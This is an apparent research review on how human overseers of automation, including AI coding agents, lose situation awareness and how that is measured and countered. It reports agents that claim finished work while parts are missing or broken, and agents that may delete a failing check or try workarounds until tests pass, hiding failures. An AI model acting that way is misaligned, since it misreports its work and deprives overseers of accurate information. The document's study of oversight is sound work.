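# Activities that keep people aware of the situation while they oversee an AI system

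## What does an overseer need to know, and how can that be measured?

The overseer of an AI system is a person who watches what it does and steps in when something goes wrong. Pilots do this with autopilots, drivers do it with cars that steer themselves, and programmers now do it with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or running commands. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate job of monitoring and intervening, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The least demanding form it describes is handover, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Even for handover, the overseer needs to know what has been going on.

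Overseers often don't know what they need to know. When a system works well, the person overseeing it has little to do and their attention wanders, so when they have to take the task back, its state is unfamiliar and they perform worse. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Most of their research on remedies has been on cockpits, control rooms and cars.

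### An hour with a coding agent

For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to move a web shop's order records from an old database to a new one. The job takes about an hour. The agent reads the existing code, edits a few dozen files, and runs commands and tests. Now and then an approval prompt appears, a request for the developer's permission to carry out one action.

Long before coding agents existed, Thomas Sheridan described this sort of work as supervisory control. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors it as it runs, intervenes where necessary, and learns something for the next plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) checked how well this description fits coding agents by watching 19 experienced developers work on their own projects and then asking them to draw their workflows. Planning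 and teaching had largely merged, because an agent can act on a plan in ordinary language. Developers judged the finished work in a separate review. Between the plan and the review, many spent part of the time not watching at all. Some started other agents on other jobs, and one mentioned YouTube. Anything an overseer does besides watching the system is called a secondary task. Another developer read the agent's output for a while, left, and came back, stopping the agent only if something looked seriously wrong.

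To stop the agent at the right moment, the developer needs a mental model, a working understanding of how the system behaves that lets them infer what it is doing now and will do next. With a coding agent, the developer needs to model both the agent and the code. *Rasoi* (2026), which presents a tool for visualising agents' changes, describes programmers' mental models as organised knowledge that ranges from implementation details to the architecture of the whole program. The agent keeps changing that program while the developer is elsewhere. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer described reading the code after each run to keep their mental model of it intact.

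An agent's own report is an unreliable way to learn what it has done. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 41% said they often met agents that claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken. Researchers usually measure workload, the mental effort a task demands, by asking people to rate it. Supervision can be demanding even when overall workload falls. In the same survey, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but half of all respondents both said this and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

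### Perception, comprehension, projection

A mental model is standing knowledge. Situation awareness is what the person knows about this particular moment, and Mica Endsley's definition of 1995 divides it into three levels. Perception is noticing what matters in the situation, comprehension is understanding what it means, and projection is working out what will happen next. Forty minutes into the database job, the developer should be able to answer a question at each level:

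- Perception: did the last test run pass?
- Comprehension: did it pass because the orders copied across correctly, or because the agent deleted the check that was failing?
- Projection: if the agent goes on to its next step, will the old database still be there to return to?

An overseer can answer the perception question by glancing at a green tick, but that glance doesn't answer the other two questions. The overseer also needs a mental model of the agent to answer the projection question, because the answer depends on whether this agent tends to clean up after itself.

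Alertness is different from situation awareness. A developer can be wide awake but absorbed in email, and unable to answer any of the three questions. This report uses two terms for lapses in watching. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare events as the time spent watching for them grows, and complacency is checking a system less than its real reliability warrants. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. A remedy might therefore improve one without changing the other, which can only be detected by measuring both.

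*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, quotes a critic who called situation awareness "just a label" for a variety of mental processes. Other critics object to treating awareness as something in one person's head, when in practice it is spread over a team and its instruments. Another concern is that people can easily blame an operator for "lost situation awareness" after an accident. All 14 reviews still refer to Endsley's three levels, and the best-tested measure follows them closely.

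### Asking people what they know

That measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the task at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens, and asks the person about the current state or future of the process. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was really happening. In the developer's case, the experimenter would halt the agent at minute 23, hide the editor and the terminal, and ask the three questions above and perhaps ten others.

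Moens and colleagues advise three to five practice rounds, then at least two or three freezes per session, spaced three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes. Each freeze should include 10 to 15 questions and last no more than two minutes. Researchers should score the levels separately. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that each question should concern something relevant to the operator's awareness and have an answer that is plainly right or wrong.

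SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5% of 152 studies that compared conditions in which awareness should differ, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. These are good results, with some reservations. Some of the studies may have had no difference to detect, so a null result doesn't necessarily mean SAGAT failed. The validity evidence also comes from reviews by Endsley, who devised the technique, though they cover more than 200 studies by many teams. Published studies may also have used better questions than unpublished ones.

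SAGAT requires freezing the task, which can't be done with a car in traffic but is much easier with a coding agent. It also measures awareness only during the freezes, not between them. Its questions can direct attention, too. A developer asked about the old database at minute 23 will probably still be watching it at minute 30. None of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload from the freezes found any, but that does not settle whether the questions change awareness itself, which Moens and colleagues leave open. Although this effect would distort the measurement, it might help overseers stay aware, a possibility that a later section discusses.

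The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures situation awareness without pausing the task. The experimenter asks questions one at a time while the displays stay in view, and records whether each answer is right. The experimenter also records how long each answer took, on the assumption that someone who already knows the answer will respond faster than someone who has to search for it. People may put off a question until a convenient moment, which biases the sample because they postpone questions when they are busiest. SPAM detected the expected differences in only 64% of studies, and its scores tend to vary with workload. In six of 15 studies, the questions harmed performance or raised workload.

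Self-ratings avoid interrupting people. After the session, people rate their own awareness on a scale, most often the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). This is easy and inexpensive, but it mostly measures something other than awareness. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART scores and answers to questions about the situation. SART scores do rise and fall with workload, and self-rated awareness does so with confidence. The outcome also affects ratings, so a developer whose database move succeeded is likely to remember having been well aware of what was happening. Confidence is still worth recording alongside a better measure, because overseers who wrongly feel well informed have no reason to look again. Trained observers can rate people's behaviour instead, as they often do in medicine, but their ratings tend to be less reliable for awareness than for other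 skills such as communication.

### Reading awareness from the body

Eye tracking and physiological sensors provide a continuous record without the need for questions. A gaze record can show that the developer's eyes rested on the deleted check, but not whether the developer understood what the deletion meant, so it is evidence only of perception. Moens and colleagues report on ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and four of them found a significant correlation. Pupil size, heart rate and similar measures are hard to interpret because they also respond to workload and stress.

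Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to do better by combining six kinds of sensor, including an eye tracker and scalp electrodes that record brain activity (EEG). (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) In the laboratory, 31 people spent 24 minutes on simulated piloting tasks, including keeping fuel tanks at the right level. The task froze twelve times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91. The questions tested perception (for example, whether a pump was on), comprehension (whether a tank's level was rising) and projection (whether the tank would fall below its lower limit within 30 seconds).

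The researchers then fitted statistical models to predict the scores from the signals and tested them on data the models had not seen. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the models reached 0.36 for total awareness, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. The signals therefore carry some information about awareness, but almost none about whether the person understands what is happening. Comprehension is the level that matters most for a developer who has to tell a repaired test from a deleted one.

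### Measuring the takeover

A takeover is the change from automated to human control, whether the system or the person starts it. When the system starts it, it does so with a takeover request, a signal that tells the person to resume control. Researchers measure several things from that point on:

- the time until the person's first response;
- the quality of control afterwards, such as how steadily a driver steers or how close the car comes to a collision;
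- errors, including a wrong action or no action;
- the peak in workload as the person tries to catch up.

These can disagree, because response time is measured only up to the first action, whatever that action is. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second and swerves into an occupied lane has a better response time than one who takes three seconds to look around and then brakes gently. The developer can make the same mistake by killing the agent as soon as a red error message appears. That may leave half the orders in one database and half in the other, when reading the last twenty lines would have shown that the error was harmless and the copy nearly done.

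*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) discusses a review by Merat and Lee, who note that a driver of an automated car may be needed within milliseconds but may take seconds to get back into control. Response time alone does not show whether the driver has regained control or only moved a hand.

### Hits, false alarms and readiness to report

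The overseer often has to notice a fault before they can take over. Suppose the agent takes 100 steps in the hour and ten of them are faulty. Flagging a faulty step is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. One developer flags eight of the faulty steps and nine of the 90 sound ones, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A colleague flags nine faulty steps and 45 sound ones, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50%.

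The colleague catches more of the faulty steps, but also flags more than half of all steps. Sensitivity is how well a person tells real events from non-events, and the first developer's is higher. Criterion is how readily a person reports an event, and the colleague's is far looser. Researchers often express sensitivity as d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero for someone who flags faulty and sound steps equally often and grows as the two rates move apart. The first developer scores about 2.1 and the colleague about 1.3.

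An experiment that reports only more hits may therefore have made its participants more willing to report faults without making them better at seeing them. Hits can also fall during a long watch because people have become more reluctant to report, as Broadbent and Gregory argued in 1965. Researchers must know where all the faults are to compute either quantity. Real faults are rare and often go unrecorded, so experiments tend to rely on planted faults, which are artificial errors or targets added to test the overseer's attention or to sustain it.

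### Six families of remedy

Cabrall and colleagues sorted the proposals for keeping people engaged into six solution areas and surveyed how often the literature recommended each. They took the first 50 results of each of two Google Scholar searches and kept 34 publications. Only two were about cars, and the others were about drones, power plants, air traffic control, missile defence and similar work. Three co-authors independently marked the area that best matched each publication's advice, adding further choices where needed. A first choice earned one point and a second choice half a point. The coding-agent examples in the table are illustrations added for this report.

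| Solution area | With a coding agent, for example | Share of publications | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid the supervising role | Delegate only jobs that need no watching | under about 5% | 3.0 |
| 2. Reduce the role objectively, in time or scope | Write the code by hand for ten minutes in every thirty | around 50% | 33.5 |
| 3. Change how the role feels to the person | The developer writes the code and the agent checks it in the background | under about 20% | 5.5 |
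| 4. Train, select or reward people | Practise on old jobs in which an agent went wrong | around 50% | 23.5 |
| 5. Support thinking and mental models | Show what the agent is doing, why, and what comes next | around 70% or more | 34.0 |
| 6. Use the task and its surroundings | Show which parts of the shop each change affects | around 70% or more | 32.0 |

Area 2 includes choosing a lower level of automation, where the person does more of the sensing, deciding and acting, and the system does less. It also includes adaptive automation, in which the system's share of the work changes during operation according to a schedule, an event or the person's state. Much of area 5 is called transparency, which is how much a display shows about what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

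Reducing the role appeared in only about half of the publications, but it scored as high as the two most common areas because two of the three raters chose it first more often than any other area. When publications recommend it, it tends to be their main advice.

The figures are only rough. All three raters agreed on the first choice for six of the 34 publications, and at least two agreed on 27. Their pairwise agreement was 0.21 to 0.25 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey also counted recommendations, and a popular recommendation may still fail in an experiment. Area 1 very likely scored too low, because a search for "keeping attention in supervisory control" will seldom find papers that propose eliminating the job. Ford and Waymo had both taken that approach by deciding to skip the stage of automation at which a driver must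 watch continuously.

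## Why do people lose track of a system that works well?

Long before cars could steer themselves, psychologists understood the problem with jobs that consist only of watching. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mainly discusses industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator checks that the automatic system is working and takes over when it isn't.

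People are poorly suited to checking an automatic controller's decisions and to watching it for long periods. A company installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Citing laboratory experiments, Bainbridge wrote that a person can keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can reduce the need for constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

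Taking over from an automated system is also hard. People who control a plant by hand gradually build up a mental set of predictions and decisions about it. They may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An overseer who has to act at once has no time for this, and may also be out of practice at manual control. Bainbridge concluded that automation gives people a task that only someone already in control could do.

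Her paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and she stated the half-hour limit more firmly than later evidence supports. Researchers have since studied several separate ways overseers can lose track: their attention declines over time, other duties interrupt them, their thoughts wander, they check less because they trust the system, and the process gives them weaker feedback. A remedy for one of these may not help with another, or may make it worse.

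### The vigilance decrement: too little to do, or too much?

Norman Mackworth demonstrated the vigilance decrement in wartime research on radar operators. In a typical laboratory experiment, a participant sees a long stream of nearly identical events and has to respond to the 2% to 5% that differ. Psychologists have replicated the result many times but still disagree about why it happens.

According to underload accounts, people lose track because the task is dull, which lowers their arousal and makes them sluggish. In a variant known as mindlessness, which Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997, repetition makes responding routine and attention drifts elsewhere. According to overload accounts, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them, so detection gets worse as those resources run down.

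In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested whether mindlessness or resource depletion better explained the decline in vigilance. Sixty-four students played quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, a part appeared for a fifth of a second, shown as a large dot between two small ones. One part in 20 was damaged, with a small dot too far out. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The other half pressed it for each good part and held back for a damaged one, a task Robertson's group had designed to make responding as automatic as possible. If mindlessness explained the decline, the students who pressed the key for 19 parts out of 20 should have found the work less demanding.

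The two groups rated their workload almost identically, near the top of the scale and far above how other students rated four minutes of sorting cards. Both groups were also more distressed and less engaged than the card sorters, and had more thoughts about how well they were doing than before they started. Hits declined in both groups, but less in the group whose task was supposed to be mindless.

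These results count against the idea that people stop trying. They are weaker evidence that a mental resource runs out, because the researchers inferred depletion from the ratings, and someone who has fought boredom for 50 minutes may also rate the work as hard. The decline was modest, with time on watch accounting for about 10% of the variation in hits in the ordinary version and 1% in the other. People also had to watch constantly because a part vanished after a fifth of a second, whereas a coding agent's log stays on the screen.

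Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, find gaps in both accounts. If attention were a resource that gets used up, it shouldn't run low so soon after the start, or recover so quickly after a short break or a change of task. If routine caused the decline, people should keep performing well on complex, engaging tasks that resist becoming routine, but they decline on those too. Other theorists have tried to address these gaps. One proposal is that people gradually lose the executive control that keeps competing thoughts out. Another is that the mind keeps comparing the value of the current task with the alternatives, so attention leaves a display that seldom shows anything useful.

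The disagreement matters in practice when the overseer has an extra task. Suppose the developer supervising the database move also has to write a line every few minutes about what the agent is working on. On the underload account, this should help the developer keep catching faults late in the hour, because it raises arousal and leaves less room for other thoughts. But if routine is the problem, the extra task has to vary, or it will become routine too. Bainbridge mentions the old practice of making operators keep a log, and remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

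If the overload account is right, writing the line uses some of the same limited attention that the developer needs to watch the agent. The developer should then miss more faults than someone who only watches, and the gap should widen over the hour. Rest, clearer signals and less to watch would all be better remedies than writing the line. Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory weakens this prediction because it holds that different kinds of task draw on different mental resources. For example, a spoken question might interfere less with reading a log than a written question would.

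To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter has to measure how well people detect faults between the extra tasks as well as during them. A developer may miss a fault while writing because they are looking elsewhere, which is consistent with both accounts.

### Is perfect vigilance possible?

Sharpe and Tyndall's main claim is that perfect vigilance, meaning absolute and uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings, is impossible for people. They draw on research suggesting that attention pulses several times a second and that the brain networks behind sustained focus fluctuate. A network that is active during rest and mind wandering also supports memory and creative thought, so they regard some lapses as part of how a healthy brain works. Even highly trained lifeguards get markedly worse at surveillance within ten minutes of continuous watching.

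Some cases appear to be exceptions to the limits on sustained attention. Elite soldiers can stay vigilant beyond the usual limits, experienced Buddhist monks can reduce mind wandering for long periods, and the drug modafinil lessens the decline in vigilance over time. Sharpe and Tyndall argue that these people manage their attention better but still have limits, and that elite performers still show lapses when measured closely.

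The conclusion is probably right, but a dip in attention lasting a fraction of a second can't explain why a developer overlooks a deleted test that has been on the screen for ten minutes. Someone who oversees a slow process only needs to look often enough, so it matters more how fast and how far their performance falls. The paper's examples of how fast it falls range from ten minutes for lifeguards to 45 minutes for operators who control an industrial process directly.

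Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that passively watching automation for rare failures is perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention, and that AI is creating more such jobs. For example, a radiologist who used to look for abnormalities may now check what the software has found. They cite a review that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. They treat a hard limit on attention as an open empirical question, and accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate. Adding more overseers may not solve the problem, because each may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch the error. Very little research has tested this in teams that work with AI.

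### Interruptions and wandering thoughts in the cockpit

Airlines have tried hard to make sure that somebody is watching the aircraft. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so focused on a landing-gear light, which had failed to come on because its bulb had burnt out, that they did not notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines then divided the work so that one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot has to make set callouts when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

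In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) tested how well pilots monitor a flight. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, monitored in a full-motion simulator at NASA while a pilot hired for the experiment flew. Each monitored two arrivals and one approach, lasting 16.5 minutes on average, with nine callouts in all. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

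The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one of the 16 made all nine. They made 82% of callouts (93 of 113) when they were free of other duties as the callout came due, but only 42% (11 of 26) when they were talking or operating equipment. They did not seem to arrange their other duties around the callouts, perhaps because a pilot can't easily put off a call from air traffic control.

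Pilots reported off-task thoughts in 36% of 318 probes. The rate was about 10% when they were busy with other duties and 43% when they were not. The duties therefore helped keep pilots' minds on the flight, but they also made pilots miss callouts. An extra task meant to hold an overseer's attention could likewise make the overseer miss things.

Mind-wandering did not always hurt pilots' performance. During an arrival, altitude callouts follow one another in quick succession. Pilots whose thoughts were off the flight at the next probe had made 68% of their callouts, compared with 91% for pilots whose thoughts were on it. During an approach, when pilots have to wait for the controller's instructions, those with off-task thoughts had made more of their callouts (92%) than those with on-task thoughts (70%). Most of the off-task thoughts during the approach came while pilots were waiting. This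 suggests that pilots choose when to let their minds wander, but the evidence is circumstantial because the numbers are small (the 92% is 12 callouts out of 13) and the probes came up to two minutes after the callouts.

The same two researchers had earlier studied what pilots think about while flying with automation. Eighteen 747-400 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York's Kennedy airport, using whichever of two levels of automation they liked, and each answered eight probes about their thoughts. At the higher level, 27% of their thoughts were about the immediate task, compared with 50% at the lower level. Thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, made up 56% at the higher level and 29% at the lower. So automation seemed to free pilots to think ahead, as its designers had hoped.

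Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight in about one in five answers at either level of automation. But these thoughts made up 21% of answers when the aircraft was meeting its altitude and speed targets and 7% when it was missing them. Pilots chose their own level of automation, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one, so the comparison between levels is rough. Still, it suggests that success lets the mind wander, whether the pilot or the automation is responsible for it. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* similarly reports that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

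Responsibility also matters. In the 2015 experiment, the pilots also flew some arrivals themselves. With the highest level of automation, both pilots are, in effect, watching the same machine. Yet pilots had off-task thoughts in 21% of probes in the flying role and 41% in the monitoring role, although other tasks took up a similar share of their time in both. Casner and Schooler suspect that the monitoring role itself makes pilots feel less involved.

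### Why the pilots did not get worse over time

Pilots made the third callout of each watch as reliably as the first. The watches lasted only 16 minutes, but in the laboratory most of the decline in performance appears within the first 15. Casner and Schooler offer two reasons for the difference. First, other duties interrupted the watch so often that pilots seldom monitored for more than a few minutes at a time. Second, pilots' thoughts wandered from the start, at least as often before the descent began as later. Experienced pilots already know how seldom anything happens, whereas laboratory participants are novices who learn this during the session and pay less attention as they do.

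If this is right, part of the decline seen in the laboratory reflects people learning how little they need to do. Steady performance on the job would also not be evidence of attention, because the pilots were missing about a quarter of their callouts all along. A developer who has run a coding agent a hundred times may be inattentive from the first minute, and in that case limiting each watch to 20 minutes would not help.

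The experiment doesn't rule out depletion in longer or quieter watches. Three callouts per watch is a coarse measure, and a question every two minutes may have broken the monotony. Of the 35 missed callouts, Casner and Schooler linked nine to other duties, eight to wandering thoughts and six to both. They could not explain the remaining 12.

### Complacency

An overseer may also look away because the system doesn't seem to need watching. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that this harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants,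 while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well and the automation's reliability made no difference. On this evidence, complacency is a way of dividing attention. Someone with several tasks takes time from the one that seems to be running well without them, and may be fully alert while doing so.

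In a later experiment with a similar flight simulation, the automation failed only once in 30 minutes. People who were also doing the other flight tasks were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same drop appeared in a separate group who only watched a simple visual display, so people can start missing rare events even without other duties. That display wasn't the engine panel, however, so it is unclear how much of the drop is complacency and how much is the ordinary vigilance decrement.

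Competing demands make it harder to keep track of a system. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised displays whose automation was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants caught fewer failures when their workload was high. They were also about 2.5 times as likely to overlook a miss by the automation as a false alarm. Unlike a false alarm, a miss leaves nothing on the screen for the overseer to check. Similarly, a developer would probably notice a needless change by a coding agent more readily than a necessary one it left out.

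Even 95% reliability is low by aviation standards. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Yet Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, point out that researchers rarely test people with automation that almost never fails.

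High reliability also makes complacency harder to identify. If a system rarely fails, checking it rarely may be sensible, so an overseer who misses its one failure was not necessarily complacent. To show complacency in the strict sense, an experimenter needs to work out how often the person should have checked, given the system's reliability and the consequences of an error, and compare that with how often they did. Eye movements may help with part of this. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports different patterns for people who have disengaged from a supervisory task and people whose vigilance has dropped.

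### Weaker feedback from the process

Even an overseer who never looks away can lose track, because automation changes what is visible. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects. If a tank springs a slow leak, for example, the controller gradually opens the inlet valve to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the valve can't open any further, and by then the leak may be serious. Someone adjusting the valve by hand would have noticed that the tank needed more and more water.

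Coding agents can hide problems in much the same way. When a test fails, the agent may try one workaround after another until the test passes, and the developer sees only the passing result. A programmer writing the same code would have seen each failure and might have concluded that the design was wrong.

Bainbridge advised having the automation monitor the process for unusual movements, and making automatic systems fail obviously. Graceful degradation, in which performance worsens little by little, makes a failure harder for the overseer to notice, although people usually regard it as a strength.

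When a display leaves out information, the overseer needs either a better display or a larger part in the work. More rest or a livelier secondary task won't supply the missing information. Losing contact with the process may also help to explain why people who relied on high levels of automation knew less about their situation in an experiment Endsley and Kiris published in 1995.

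## Does leaving part of the work to the person help?

Endsley and Kiris suspected that overseers lose track of the situation partly because they no longer have to think through the task themselves. If so, designers could help by choosing a lower level of automation, which leaves the person some of the decisions.

For example, a driver who learns that the road ahead is closed could share the choice of detour with a navigation system in five ways:

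1. Manual control: the driver works out a detour alone.
2. Decision support: the system recommends detours and the driver picks one.
3. Consent: the system picks a detour but takes it only if the driver agrees.
4. Veto: the system picks a detour and takes it unless the driver objects.
5. Full automation: the system picks a detour and takes it.

Endsley and Kiris compared these five arrangements in a simulated car-navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem, either advised the participants or made the choice for them. The researchers measured awareness by asking participants questions about the situation. Later the expert system failed, and participants had to decide without it.

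Participants answered perception questions, which covered what was on the display, about equally well at every level of automation. Their comprehension of what that information meant for the trip was worse under automation, and worst when the expert system decided and acted alone. After the failure, participants who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had been making the decisions themselves. Both effects were smaller at the intermediate levels.

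Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations. People might have stopped paying attention, because watching is tedious or because they trusted the system. Automation might have changed the feedback they received. Or they might have switched from working out the answer to reading it, which the researchers called a shift from active to passive processing. They judged this shift the most likely cause. Participants got the facts right but not their meaning, whereas people who had stopped paying attention should have got both wrong.

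The explanation fits the generation effect, an older finding that people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read. But Endsley and Kiris reached their explanation by elimination. The perception questions may have been too easy to reveal a small loss of attention, and a laboratory session gives people little time to become complacent. The experiment is better evidence that passive processing can cause a loss of comprehension than that neglect seldom does. Decision time is also weak evidence of whether the decisions were good.

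### Which part should the person keep?

Choosing a detour is one decision, but most overseers face a stream of them. Endsley and Kaber divided such work into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They defined ten levels by whether the person, the computer, or both perform each function. The person monitors alone at the first level, the computer monitors alone at the last, and they share the monitoring at the eight levels in between.

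| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
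| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested all ten levels of automation with 30 students. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they had to plan. An earlier paper, Kaber and Endsley (1997), *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems*, gives the results for each level.

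Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the task three times for SAGAT questions.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they planned and the computer helped carry out the plan. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer both generated options. Endsley and Kaber report that sharing this task was worse than leaving it entirely to either one. Sharing can add work because the person has to think up options and also consider the computer's.

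When the computer failed, students regained control sooner, and did more once they had it, if they had been helping to implement the actions, for example by picking boxes one at a time. They did worse after batch processing and automated decision making, both of which let them queue boxes in advance. Batch processing was among the worst arrangements for recovery, although it had been among the best while the computer was working. Kaber and Endsley think that students who were busy planning future moves overlooked what was happening at that moment, including the failure.

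The awareness results were almost the reverse of those from the navigation task. Again only comprehension differed between levels, but this time students understood more when the computer did some or all of the selecting (levels 6, 8, 9 and 10). They had a better idea of which boxes mattered most and which were finished. One plausible reason is that the boxes kept coming, so students who didn't have to choose between them had more time to look at the rest of the screen. A driver choosing a detour has less to gain from letting the computer choose.

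When decision making was automated, students understood the situation well but recovered badly from failures. A designer who measured only awareness would have chosen an arrangement that left people poorly prepared to take over. The failures were frequent and brief, and students knew to expect more after the first one, so the experiment can't show how people would cope with a single failure after months of smooth running.

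*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives some support for keeping the person involved in the action. In its simulated flight task, the computer found and identified a target under partial automation, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This result concerns staying responsive while the automation works, not taking over from it.

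### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two amounts of automation. They divided automated work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for instance, software might flag a patient's abnormal symptoms, diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. The team counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage or extended to later stages.

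Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and treated statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time, and 0 if it has no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
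| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also to make people less aware of the situation and worse at the task when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The results for awareness were mixed, with a fall in five experiments, no change in four and a rise in two. The awareness measure also included mistakes such as following the automation's bad advice, which may come from poor awareness but do not measure it directly.

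The workload figure also deserves some caution. The meta-analysis codes workload as rising strongly with automation in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, but Endsley and Kaber reported in their summary that workload was lower when the computer did the selecting.

Performance after a failure seemed to get much worse when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that people who choose their own actions stay better prepared to act without help, partly because of the generation effect.

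The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Both used students, and both came from two of the meta-analysis's own authors. In addition, tau measures how consistently performance falls, not how far. A fall of one second in every comparison would produce the same tau as a fall of one minute, provided that both were statistically significant. Designers have reason to be careful at the boundary, but nobody has shown that performance drops sharply there.

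In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues also found no level of automation that gives the benefits without the drawbacks. They found a trade-off at each step, whereas Endsley and Kiris's results had encouraged the idea that a medium level is best. Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual control is a serious concern.

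### Do the predictions hold for professionals?

Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic control-room simulators, think this undermines the conclusions. Their dispute with David Kaber began in 2018, when Kaber published a paper that accepted much of the criticism of research on levels of automation. Kaber agreed that experiments contradict one another and that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. But he wanted to refine the levels by describing in more detail what people do at each one.

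Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report Kaber's argument that levels of automation are useful to designers and that nobody should discard them until there is something better. They replied that a model isn't useful if its predictions are poor, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it. They doubt that finer levels will help, because they suspect the concept itself is faulty.

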